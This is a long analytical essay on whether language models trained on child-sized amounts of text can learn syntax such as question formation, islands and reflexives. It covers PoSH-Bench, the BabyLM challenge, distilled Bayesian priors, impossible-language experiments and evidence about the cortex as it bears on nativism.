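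The second group covers islands, the parts of a sentence that a question word can't come from. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is good English, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" isn't, because it asks about somebody inside the "after" phrase. The restriction on asking about Selim and his bike is also an island restriction. The third covers reflexives, which linguists discuss under "binding". The fourth covers "wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?", where "who" would be the person laughing.

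PoSH-Bench has 4,500 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, divided among nine sub-tests. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a large commercial model, to pick the grammatical sentence, it got more than 90 per cent right on every sub-test.

They trained their own models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, to cover most of the range of estimates for a five-year-old, and on 100 million, to represent early adolescence. The models were mainly transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. About three-quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was speech or close to it, such as talk to children, film subtitles and adult conversation. The rest was mostly simple written English, including some AI-generated stories.

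They removed direct evidence from those three sets but left it in the 100-million-word set. Direct evidence means sentences that fit the right rule and contradict the tempting wrong one, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" for questions. They could identify it for only two of the constructions, making up 0.22 per cent of sentences for questions and 0.067 per cent for reflexives. At those rates, the 1.4 million sentences of the smallest set would include about 3,000 such sentences for questions and 900 for reflexives, though they designed the filter to err towards removing too much. When they checked 1,000 suspicious sentences of each kind by hand, they found that the filter had missed none for questions and six for reflexives.

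The comparison models were 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it using counts of word sequences and cannot represent a clause. The table gives the percentage of pairs each type of model got right.

| Construction | Model | 10M words | 30M words | 50M words | 100M words (unfiltered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | Transformer | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| Islands | 5-gram | 58.3 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
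| Questions | Transformer | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| Questions | 5-gram | 60.7 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Reflexives | Transformer | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Reflexives | 5-gram | 45.3 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| "Wanna" | Transformer | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 |
| "Wanna" | 5-gram | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.6 | 73.6 |

### How much of this is grammar

The transformers scored above chance on all four constructions after only 10 million words, as Yang and colleagues emphasise. But the test used so many pairs that even a poor score, such as 52.8 per cent on reflexives, can be reliably above chance. On questions, the transformers stayed close to chance, and with more data their score drifted down from 55.7 to 51.9 per cent, which is statistically no better than guessing. LSTMs, an older type of network, fell from 53.4 to 45.1 per cent.

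The 5-gram models beat the transformers on questions at every size. On "wanna" they matched the transformers at 10 million words and beat them at 30 million. 5-gram models have no knowledge of clauses, so a transformer with a similar score need not have any either. The two sentences in a "wanna" pair differ only in the question word, so a model could do well by learning which question words tend to occur with which verbs. From 50 million words the transformers do better than the 5-gram models on "wanna", but the main evidence that they learn structure comes from islands and, from 30 million words, reflexives.

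Results on the island sub-tests were mixed. On islands made by "after" phrases and similar phrases, the transformers scored 73.5 per cent at 10 million words and the 5-gram models 72.4. By 50 million words the transformers were clearly ahead, with 91.3 per cent against 82.0. They were also well ahead on islands made by words like "whether". But on islands made by relative clauses, which rule out "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", they stayed below 50 per cent until the 100-million-word set, where they reached 65.4.

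About three-quarters of the improvement on reflexives came from one sub-test, which includes pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself" and "The boy said the girl likes himself". Transformers' scores on it rose from 61.0 to 91.1 per cent. But the right person in these sentences is also the nearest one, so a child who had wrongly adopted the nearest-noun rule would pass too. The other sub-test includes both sentences where the nearest noun is wrong, such as "The woman said that the man who helped the girl likes himself", and sentences where it is right, such as "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". Following the nearest-noun rule would therefore give a score of about 50 per cent, and the transformers scored between 44 and 55 per cent. They may have learned that rule rather than the clause rule that adults follow.

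In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children's accuracy on questions rose from 38 per cent below the age of about four and a half to 80 per cent above it. Their accuracy on reflexives rose from 57.5 per cent at four to 89.4 per cent at six. The children acted out or produced sentences, so their percentages aren't on the same scale as a network's. The direction of change is still informative, because children improved greatly on questions while hearing perhaps ten million more words, whereas the transformers didn't improve at all with ten times the data.

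### Adding evidence and adding biases

The missing direct evidence might explain the poor scores, so in a second experiment Yang and colleagues restored it at its natural rate. At 50 million words, the transformers' score on questions rose from 53.8 to 54.1 per cent, while their score on reflexives fell from 65.1 to 62.1. Yang and colleagues found no consistent benefit across the sizes and constructions they tested. Sampson's reply to the poverty of the stimulus argument is that the evidence is available to children, but a learner must also be able to use it, and these networks apparently couldn't.

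The researchers also trained networks on Wikipedia, whose sentences are about three times as long as those in the child-like sets. The child-like text worked better overall, but much of its advantage came from "wanna", which rarely appears in an encyclopaedia. On questions, the transformers trained on Wikipedia scored higher at every size, at around 60 per cent. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists questions among the constructions for which child-like text was better. More complex sentences may help networks learn the rule for forming questions, but here they didn't help much.

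The third experiment asked whether built-in biases would close the gap. Yang and colleagues gave transformers three kinds of help and trained them on 10 million words:

- Some first practised on an invented language of matching brackets, which might encourage a network to expect units nested inside other units.
- Some had their attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the others, steered by grammatical diagrams of the training sentences. A separate program supplied the diagrams.
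- Some began with a handicap that made distant words hard to use and faded as training went on, in imitation of a young child's limited memory.

Yang and colleagues class the diagrams and brackets as linguistic biases and the memory handicap as a general one. The diagrams raised scores on three broad grammar tests the most, followed by the memory handicap. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were small and inconsistent, and no bias reliably closed the gap. The diagrams helped somewhat with questions and reflexives, and the brackets and memory handicap together helped with islands.

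The result with the diagrams should worry nativists a little. A network given the structure of every sentence it reads has, in one respect, more help than universal grammar would give a child, who still has to work out the structure of what she hears. But Yang and colleagues tried only one way of building in each bias, at one size of training set, and they accept that other versions might do better. The form of the help may also matter. The diagrams show how the words of a particular sentence relate to one another, whereas nativists say children are born knowing which rules a language could have.

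### The BabyLM challenge

The small networks in PoSH-Bench are fairly standard, and better designs exist. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Its main test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that works like PoSH-Bench but covers ordinary constructions such as subject-verb agreement.

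Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after training on 100 million. Individual adults score about 90 per cent. GPT-BERT learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. Bazin and colleagues observe that small models learn most of what they learn from the first 10 million words, and that more data does little to improve their performance on the constructions they are bad at.

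In the third round, in 2025, no new entry beat the record for the larger category. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compares the new entries with versions of GPT-BERT trained under the same rules. The best new entry averaged 58.4 across the language tasks, and the best GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. GPT-BERT was also ahead on "human-likeness", which combines measures such as how well a model predicts the time people take to read a word. In the smaller category, new entries beat GPT-BERT on both measures. The most popular idea was to order the training material, for example from easy to hard, as one might with a child, but the most effective entries changed the network or what it was trained to predict. Some of the models matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, so ordinary grammar doesn't require an enormous training set.

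The fourth round, in 2026, added a category in which models train on at most 100 million tokens in total across English, Dutch and Chinese. As of 6 May, the best score in that category on English BLiMP was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

These results are impressive for so little text, but the text differs from what a child hears. Bazin and colleagues point out that only about 19 per cent of the words in the 2024 winner's training data were transcribed speech, and only about 10 per cent were speech to children. Contestants may also show a model its text up to ten times, so a model with a budget of 100 million words can take in a billion. The organisers justify this by saying that people remember what they have heard and can go on learning from it. That seems plausible, but nobody has shown that children replay everything they have heard ten times. Since 2026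 the main categories have also allowed feedback from a teacher model. If a teacher model trained on trillions of words corrects the small model's English, the small model's score no longer shows what could be learned from a child's experience.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models don't show whether syntax can be learned without language-specific biases, which seems right for the disputed constructions. They also infer that networks must differ computationally from children, because training networks on speech to children rather than on Wikipedia makes little consistent difference. This inference is less convincing because, as they mention, Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech directed at them, so language learning in general may not depend much on it.

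### Whether language models refute Chomsky

Steven Piantadosi, who worked on the program-finding model with Yuan Yang, takes a much stronger view in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. As Dupre describes the argument, large models make so few grammatical mistakes that they are the best theory of human language we have, if we judge theories by how well they predict. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have nothing that predicts nearly as well. On this argument, we should give up the assumptions the models do without, including innate grammar and a sharp division between syntax and meaning.

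The linguist Roni Katzir rejected this in a 2023 reply. He has since tested it with Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla in a paper in *Linguistic Inquiry*, which Tel Aviv University announced in *New article by Prof. Roni Katzir* (2026). They challenged an earlier finding by Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy that networks adequately learn how question words move, including islands. Lan, Chemla and Katzir chose harder cases. In "Which article did you file without reading?", the article is missing from two places, after "file" and after "reading". The second gap is inside an island, where it would normally be forbidden, as in "Which article did you file the report without reading?" The first gap makes it acceptable, so a learner has to acquire both the restriction and an exception to it. They also tested pairs like "Which article did you file and read?" and the unacceptable "Which article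 did you file and read the report?"

Networks trained on roughly 10 million words of children's conversations did hardly better than chance on either kind. When the researchers added artificial examples of both constructions to the training text, one of the networks improved considerably. So that network could learn the pattern, and it had apparently failed before because ordinary speech contained too few examples. The researchers tentatively conclude that children's input really is too poor, which supports the nativist.

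They have shown only that the input was too poor for that network. A different general learner might get more out of the same conversations, as Yuan Yang and Piantadosi's model did from its few strings. The experiment uses a network to measure how much information the speech contains, but it can measure only what that network can extract.

Piantadosi's argument has a similar but larger gap. The models whose fluency impresses him learned from hundreds of thousands of times as much text as a child, so they can't show that children manage without innate grammar. We also want a theory of language to explain as well as predict. Dupre says that anyone who replaces grammars with language models must still account for the facts that led linguists to propose grammars, such as islands, and explain why those facts are as they are. A network may correctly assign a low probability to a sentence that violates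 an island constraint, but that doesn't explain why English has the constraint.

### What a possibility proof can establish

A network that learned the disputed constructions from a child's experience would be a possibility proof for the second premise, provided it had no unfair advantage. Dupre takes two main conditions for this from Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman. The network must not make up for the missing evidence in a way that children can't, and it must not contain a language-specific bias.

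On the first condition, networks have both advantages and handicaps. Their text is already divided into words, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. But networks can't see what people are talking about, and usually nobody answers them. Sight may help a network learn words. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a camera that a child wore over about a year and a half, and it learned to match words to pictures of things about as well as a much larger system. But blind children acquire language too, so lack of sight is probably not the main reason networks fail on questions and reflexives. Dupre adds that more information can make a learner's task harder, because there are more hypotheses to consider.

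The second condition is harder to check. Engineers don't write grammar into a transformer, but they did design it for text, and its attention mechanism is good at connecting words that are far apart. That could amount to a bias towards the kind of structure human languages have. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that several kinds of network had no built-in preference for hierarchical rules, which makes the worry less pressing for those networks. (Other researchers put such preferences into networks deliberately, and some compare how easily networks learn real and impossible languages.)

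A network's failure to learn a rule proves much less than a success would. A success shows that the text contains enough information for some general learner to learn the rule. A failure may mean that the text is too poor or that transformers are inefficient learners. The flat scores on questions therefore don't prove universal grammar, but empiricists still have to explain what general ability children have that these networks lack.

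Even a perfect score wouldn't settle what the network had learned. Linguists distinguish *competence*, what speakers know about their language, from *performance*, what they actually say and understand. Poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments are about competence. A 5-gram model chooses the right sentence 82 per cent of the time on islands made by "after" phrases, without representing phrases at all. A transformer might do the same thing with subtler cues. To refute a nativist who thinks children learn the clause rule, a network must have learned that rule or something equivalent, because a collection of other patterns could also lead it to choose "herself" where an adult would on the test.

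Researchers use probing and intervention studies to look for linguists' grammatical categories inside a network. In a probing study, they train a second, simpler program to read a grammatical property, such as whether the subject is plural, from the network's internal activity. If the program succeeds, the information is there, though the network may not be using it. In an intervention study, they alter that activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly, for example from "is" to "are". If it does, that is better evidence that the network relies on something like the linguist's category.

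Dupre doubts that networks will turn out to have grammars like ours. Speakers' grammar, memory, beliefs and goals all shape the text that networks learn from, and the most compact summary of that mixture need not contain the grammar as a separate part. This is a good point about prediction, but children learn from the same mixture. If they recover the grammar from it, the mixture alone can't prevent a network from doing so. The argument works only if children have some help in separating the grammar from everything else, and nativists and empiricists would disagree about whether that help is specific to language.

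## How strong a learner's biases must be

The small networks in PoSH-Bench fell short of children on questions and reflexives, and none of the three biases that Xiulin Yang's team added reliably closed the gap. An empiricist can answer that the networks still lack some modest bias that children have, but nobody can test that answer until "modest" is defined.

### Measuring a bias

The most practical measure of a bias's strength is how much data it saves. Researchers can train two learners that differ only in the bias and compare how many examples each needs to reach the same score. The result depends on what the learners are learning, because a bias that supplies a given number of bits of information saves many more sentences when each sentence provides little evidence.

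A bias can also be measured by the length in bits of the shortest instructions that would give it to a learner without it. The instruction "prefer short programs" is much shorter than a catalogue of syntactic islands and their exceptions. If the bias is innate in people, evolution had to put that much information into their genes.

The third measure is whether the bias helps with anything besides language. Researchers can test this by giving the biased learner tunes, plans or pictures to learn and seeing whether it still has an advantage.

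A bias can be strong by one of these measures and weak by another. Yang and Piantadosi's program-finding learner has a bias that takes little information to specify and is not obviously about language, yet it saves an enormous number of examples. A bias can therefore greatly reduce the data a learner needs without being the kind nativists propose. In the premise that a general learner with modest biases could acquire language, "modest" should mean that the biases take little information to specify and are useful outside language. We can then judge whether a modest bias is enough by how much data it saves.

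### Distilling a prior into a network

Yang and Piantadosi's learner is too slow to handle real English. Neural networks can handle it, but their biases are weak. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to combine the two by giving a network the bias of a Bayesian learner before it saw any English. Their method has five steps:

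1. They express the bias as a probability distribution over artificial languages. A few operations define each language, such as joining strings, choosing between them, repeating them, nesting copies inside one another, and keeping two parts of a string in step. Languages that need fewer operations are more probable. One simple language is "A, then one or more C's, then F or B", which includes ACF and ACCB.
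2. They draw 25,000 languages at random from this distribution.
3. They start a network with random connection weights, make a copy, and train the copy on between 10 and 200 strings from one of the languages. Then they test the copy on a new sample from the same language.
4. They calculate how different starting weights would have reduced the copy's mistakes, and move the original network's weights slightly in that direction. They discard the copy.
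5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next language.

At the end, the network has starting weights from which it can quickly learn a new language of this kind. Researchers call such procedures meta-learning, or learning to learn. McCoy and Griffiths use the procedure to build a learner with a bias they have chosen, and don't suggest that children acquire their biases this way.

They couldn't use Yang and Piantadosi's operations unchanged. When they drew 10,000 languages from the prior based on them, 94.4 per cent contained only a single string, which would have given the network very little to train on.

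### What the distilled prior gained

McCoy and Griffiths first tested the network on the 56 artificial languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which had been in its training. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, whereas an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The network with distilled weights took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner could take days.

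They then trained both networks on English that parents had spoken to their children. They measured how well each network predicted the next word by its perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the network predicts as well as if it had narrowed the choice to 20 equally likely words. The last row of the table comes from the published article, and the first two come from its preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023).

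| Training text | Hidden units in network | Perplexity, random start | Perplexity, distilled start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 words | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| 4.3 million words | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 8.6 million words | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.66 |

The first row shows the largest reported gain. The other two allow a rough estimate of the data saved. Doubling the text from 4.3 to 8.6 million words lowered the ordinary network's perplexity by about 16 per cent. At that rate, the distilled start was equivalent to about 13 per cent more text at 4.3 million words and only 2 per cent more at 8.6 million, compared with a tenfold saving on artificial languages.

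McCoy and Griffiths point out that this comparison is a slightly unfair test of the bias, because a bias matters most where the data leave a question open, and the test text closely resembled the training text. So they also tested the networks on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where the distilled start raised accuracy by between a third of a percentage point and about 1.3 points. The clearest gains were on sentences with repeated phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". When they removed those sentences from one of the four tests, the advantage on that test disappeared.

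They also removed single operations from the prior to see whether the network's behaviour changed to match. It did on artificial languages, where a network whose prior lacked repetition was worse at languages that needed it. The effects on English were harder to predict. For example, removing the operation that keeps two parts of a string in step also made the network worse at repeated phrases.

The bias's operations and their probabilities would fit on a page or two. But the resulting network has about 17 million weights, and an engineer can produce them only by running all 25,000 rounds of practice. Genes would need some shorter way to specify a brain with the same bias, and the experiment doesn't provide one.

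Critics disagree with McCoy and Griffiths about what kind of bias this is. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the article, describes the prior as "something akin to a Universal Grammar" and argues that the simulations don't show rapid learning of English. The complaint about rapid learning is fair, given how little data the prior saved. The comparison with universal grammar seems too strong, because the prior contains nothing about clauses, subjects or islands, and tunes and daily routines also involve repetition and nesting. Still, McCoy and Griffiths tested this network only on artificial languages and English, so whether the prior would help outside language is a guess. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used the same method to help networks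 learn concepts, but with a prior for concepts, so their result shows that the method works outside language but doesn't test the language prior there.

### What the network takes from its practice

A network may improve after this training without acquiring a bias toward simple languages. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested this in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, using 5,000 artificial languages with definitions of up to 100 bits. They trained some networks mostly on the simple languages and others mostly on the complex ones. If the training worked by instilling a bias toward simplicity, training on complex languages should have made the networks worse, but both groups improved by about the same amount.

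Goodale and colleagues then had networks practise on only one language. If that language required counting, such as one with equal runs of a's, b's and c's, the practice could help as much as practising on all 5,000 languages. Practice on languages that can be learned without counting or copying helped little. None of the practice helped another type of network, the GRU, which can't learn to count in this way. The researchers conclude that practice builds useful mechanisms, in this case a counter, into the starting weights. They inferred the counter from these results and didn't look for it inside the network.

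If they are right, the bias is easier to instil than it seemed, since one language is enough, and more general, since counting is useful for many things. But it is a strange bias to want in a child learning English. Linguists have long noticed that grammatical rules refer to clauses and phrases and hardly ever to a word's position, such as third or fourth, so a bias toward counting would help mainly with rules that human languages avoid.

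*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that starting weights aren't a prior. A prior influences a Bayesian learner for as long as it studies its data, whereas starting weights only place the network near a good solution, and further training can move it away. McCoy and Griffiths had trained their network on each small set of strings for 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained it for 55, it became worse at predicting new strings, as networks do when they start to memorise.

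The network's success on artificial languages also depended partly on the test, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. After training on 1,000 strings of the form "aaabbb", the network had a perfect score, but Well and colleagues found that it correctly predicted where such a string should end only up to 38 a's. Training on 100,000 strings raised this limit to 45. Yang and Piantadosi's learner had found the rule itself, so it would work on strings of any length.

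The failure suggests that the network learned an approximation to the rule. It doesn't make the network a bad model of people, because no human listener could keep track of 39 nested clauses either. The network's starting weights are still an inductive bias in the broad sense, but the bias wears off with training.

### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky holds that language models tell us little about human language because they learn impossible languages as readily as real ones. Andrea Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa developed the argument in 2023. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguists have identified languages that would work well for communication but that children couldn't naturally learn. A learner that doesn't distinguish these from real languages must learn very differently from a child.

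In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that language models learn anything equally well. They altered English text in several ways and trained a small language model, GPT-2, on each version. The "shuffle" languages reorder the words of each sentence, some at random and some by a fixed scheme. The "reverse" languages reverse all or part of each sentence. In the "hop" languages, a marker that belongs with the verb appears several places after it. Each group has a control that is ordinary English or close to it, with the same added markers where necessary. GPT-2 learned the versions that follow known rules of human language better than those that don't, which contradicts the claim.

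Some of these comparisons can't reveal a bias, though. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so choosing one at random can add up to 21.8 bits of pure chance to a sentence:

log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8

That comes to about 2.2 bits per word, enough to multiply perplexity by 4.5, so even a perfect learner would find this text harder to predict than English. Reversing whole sentences, by contrast, adds no unpredictability, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. A learner with no preference about direction would predict reversed and ordinary text equally well. Reversals and fixed reorderings are therefore better evidence of a bias than random shuffles.

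*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the whole line of research. It argues that the impossible languages that are hard for language models to learn are just more complex or more random than English. It also argues that the models learn several other impossible languages easily, which counts against them as models of human learners.

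The linguist Tim Hunter raised another problem in a 2025 article cited in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025). He objected that Kallini and colleagues hadn't compared impossible languages with ones whose rules refer to phrases. In this kind of hop experiment, the impossible language puts the marker three places after the verb, and the control puts it immediately after. A learner can follow either rule by counting places from the verb, with a count of zero for the control. A preference for the control might then be only a preference for short distances. A fairer control would place the marker at the end of the verb's phrase, however long the phrase is.

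*Anything Goes?* (2025) repeated the experiment in more languages, using texts with the same content in each. GPT-2 mostly learned a real language better than impossible versions of it, though the difference was weaker for some versions that only shuffled nearby words. But across all the languages, the real and impossible groups overlapped, so an impossible version of one language could be easier for GPT-2 to learn than another real language. Children learn all the real languages, so the limit on what they can learn can't simply be a level of difficulty for GPT-2.

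*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the design to eight further languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and found that GPT-2 did not reliably distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. By contrast, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) describes new experiments in which models again learned natural languages differently from impossible ones, using impossible languages that depend on rigid word positions.

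Part of the disagreement is over what results to expect. Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages from less to more impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls this ranking arbitrary because it isn't based on how many rules of human language each language breaks. Without an independent ranking, it is hard to say whether a model should have more trouble with one impossible language than with another.

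The preference also seems weak. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, argue that large models master shuffle, reverse and hop languages. If so, a bigger learner can overcome whatever preference GPT-2 has, whereas nativists usually mean a limit on what a child can learn at all. To measure the preference's strength properly, researchers would have to report how much more text a network needs to learn an impossible language as well as it learns the original. A gap in perplexity after equal training doesn't directly give that number.

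### A preference about word order

Word order around a noun is a more promising case of a shared preference. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" and not "fluffy two dogs". The adjective modifies "dogs" and the number modifies "fluffy dogs", so the words closest in meaning stand closest together. Linguists call such an order scope-homomorphic. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) cites a survey in which 472 of 576 languages followed this pattern.

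People prefer the scope-homomorphic order of modifiers even when nobody has shown it to them. In a 2014 experiment by Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger, adults learned an invented language in which each noun had only one modifier. When they later had to use two, they mostly chose this order. A later study found the same preference in speakers whose own language goes against it, so native-language habits probably aren't the whole explanation.

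Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld gave transformers a similar problem. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and replaced every noun phrase that had more than one modifier with versions that had only one, so "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs". They trained networks of three sizes on the altered text and tested each on 150 pairs of phrases in both orders. The smallest network preferred the human-like order in 76.0 per cent of cases and the other two in 73.3 and 70.0 per cent, but the differences between sizes were not significant.

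The networks' preference differed somewhat from the human one. They were most consistent on phrases like "these two dogs", where the two smaller networks chose correctly 94 per cent of the time. They were weakest on phrases like "these fluffy dogs", where people usually show the strongest preference.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld tested a simple statistical explanation, that a learner could put a modifier nearer the noun the more strongly the two are associated. Adjectives are more strongly associated with particular nouns than numbers are, and numbers more strongly than "this" and "that". The pattern held on average in the training text, but strength of association predicted the networks' choices on individual phrases only 52 to 54 per cent of the time, so the networks were apparently relying on something else.

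The filter may have left in some indirect evidence. The researchers didn't count "the" as a modifier, so a phrase like "the two dogs" could stay in the text. A network that treated "these" like "the" could have inferred that "these" comes first. That can't explain everything, since it doesn't apply to numbers and adjectives, and it would also predict a strong preference for "these fluffy dogs".

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld conclude that the preference for scope-homomorphic order can emerge without strong innate constraints, and their result supports this. The networks had no built-in rule about modifiers. But they learned the preference from the rest of English, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the text and how much from the transformer. Training a network on a language with the opposite order would be a stricter test, because some people prefer the scope-homomorphic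 order even when their own language uses the opposite one.

### Whether transformers have a hidden language bias

A transformer with no explicit grammar built in may still get a helpful bias from its attention mechanism. In "The man who did read the book will leave", attention can connect "man" with "will" in a single step, whereas an LSTM passes information along the sentence one word at a time.

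Attention makes such connections possible but doesn't necessarily favour the right ones. To turn that sentence into a question, a learner has to move "will" to the front, but a transformer's design would let it connect the front of the sentence with "did" just as easily.

In 2020, McCoy, Frank and Linzen found that several kinds of network had no preference for hierarchical rules, and newer experiments with transformers give little sign of a strong preference either. The transformers in PoSH-Bench stayed near chance on questions even with 100 million words and direct evidence. McCoy and Griffiths found that their distilled prior helped transformers less than it helped LSTMs, which they attribute to LSTMs being better at some of the patterns in the artificial languages. On islands, however, the PoSH-Bench transformers did much better than the 5-gram models, so easy access to distant words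 may well help there.

Any bias from attention is modest by the other two measures. A transformer's design fits into a few hundred lines of code. Its inventors developed it for translation, but engineers now also use it for images and protein structures, so it isn't dedicated to language in Dupre's sense. It is harder to rule out that years of selection for good language models have tuned many small design choices to language, such as how a network represents a word's position. Researchers could test this by checking whether a change that improves learning from as much English as a child gets also improves learning of other sequences, such as music.

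### Whether shared biases can be general ones

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dilemma that these experiments pose for defenders of language models. A network counts against nativism only if it lacks the language-specific biases that nativists attribute to children. But to resemble a human learner, it should share human preferences, including a preference for possible languages over impossible ones. The more human-like its preferences are, the more it looks as though someone built in the disputed biases.

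The encyclopedia's suggested solution is that networks and people share general biases, such as a preference for patterns that are easy to compress. There is some evidence that networks have such biases. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues argue that a network's architecture gives it a prior that favors simpler functions. They studied Boolean functions, which turn a list of true-or-false inputs into a single true or false and have nothing to do with grammar. Networks can also reuse structure learned in another domain. Goodale and colleagues cite work by Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky in which training on music helped networks learn natural language afterwards.

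It is less clear that general biases produce the human preferences. A preference for simplicity would make fixed shuffles hard, because the learner needs a separate scheme for each sentence length. But "reverse the sentence" and "put the marker three words after the verb" are short instructions, and no known language uses either. A learner biased only toward short descriptions should find them easy, as networks sometimes do. On word order, the networks came closer to human preferences, but the general explanation that Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld tested failed.

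A general limit on memory may better explain why children are less permissive than neural networks about the grammatical rules they learn. People hear speech once, in order, and forget the exact words within seconds, so a rule that required counting three words past a verb would be hard for anyone to use in conversation, whatever their grammatical biases. A transformer can access all the words at once and has no such difficulty. On this view, the bias that networks lack is a restriction on memory that applies to music as well as conversation. PoSH-Bench tested only one crude imitation of this restriction, with inconsistent results. Learners' weak preferences can also grow stronger as languages pass from one generation to the next, so individual learners may not need to find reversed sentences impossible.

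An empiricist can also decline to make both claims about the same network. A possibility proof requires only that a network learn English from a child's experience without language-specific help. The network could learn reversed English equally well and still refute the claim that general learning can't reach the target. It wouldn't explain why no community speaks reversed English, but it would defeat the nativist argument from thin evidence. Networks don't yet provide that proof for the disputed constructions, because clearly modest biases haven't reduced the amount of data they need by enough. The distilled prior comes closest on artificial languages, and on English it saved the equivalent of a few weeks of listening.

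## Whether the human cortex has language built in

Even if a network learned the clause rule for reflexives from as much speech as a child hears, that would not show that children learn it the same way. The third of the five premises is that the human cortex is a general learner with modest biases, and only evidence about brains can support that.

The evidence has to support two claims. The first is Byrnes's hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch, producing nothing useful until it has learned. The second, which his hypothesis leaves open, is that the cortex's way of learning isn't specialised for language.

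### Evidence that the cortex starts out empty

Of the four kinds of evidence in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes is most persuaded by how useful the hypothesis has been to him as a working assumption. For years he has tried to explain facts about neuroscience and psychology while assuming that the cortex has to learn everything it does. This rules out so many explanations that he would expect to get stuck quickly if it were false, and he reports that he hasn't. That is a reasonable way to test a theory, but Byrnes both proposes the explanations and decides whether they are good. He also suggests a test that other people can apply, which is to look for something the cortex does that nobody can explain as learned. Grammar is an obvious candidate. The small transformers in PoSH-Bench didn't learn to form questions from a child's amount of text, and so far nobody has shown how a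 cortex would.

Newborns provide a more direct test. If the cortex has learned nothing at birth, anything useful a newborn does must come from elsewhere, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex doesn't control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He warns that experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since they also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, an infant has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb. A bigger problem for the language debate is that newborns don't talk. An innate grammar could mature at the age of two, much as teeth come through after birth,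 and no experiment on newborns would detect it.

Byrnes also appeals to *cortical uniformity*, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. Adults use the cortex for seeing, hearing, moving, planning and talking, and Byrnes can't see how a uniform cortex could do all of this unless its parts had learned different jobs from different inputs and signals. Transformers are a precedent, because engineers can train this one type of network to produce text, images, music or robot movements.

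Byrnes's evidence for uniformity includes the way one type of cortex shades into another. Some areas have three layers of cells and others have six, with a fairly continuous range of forms in between. Variations on a single algorithm could produce such a range, whereas two unrelated algorithms would have no working intermediates. He accepts that the areas also differ in layer thickness, neuron shape and connections, and he cites a study that distinguishes 180 areas. He compares these differences to different settings of one learning algorithm, and acknowledges that opinions vary.

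Even if the cortex is uniform, it may not learn from scratch, because two networks can have the same design and learning rule but different starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths's distilled network differed from a randomly initialised one only in its starting weights, and it learned artificial languages from about a tenth as many examples. Some researchers think that evolution "pretrained" the cortex, giving it connections that are useful from the start. Byrnes rejects this idea, but it is compatible with a uniform algorithm.

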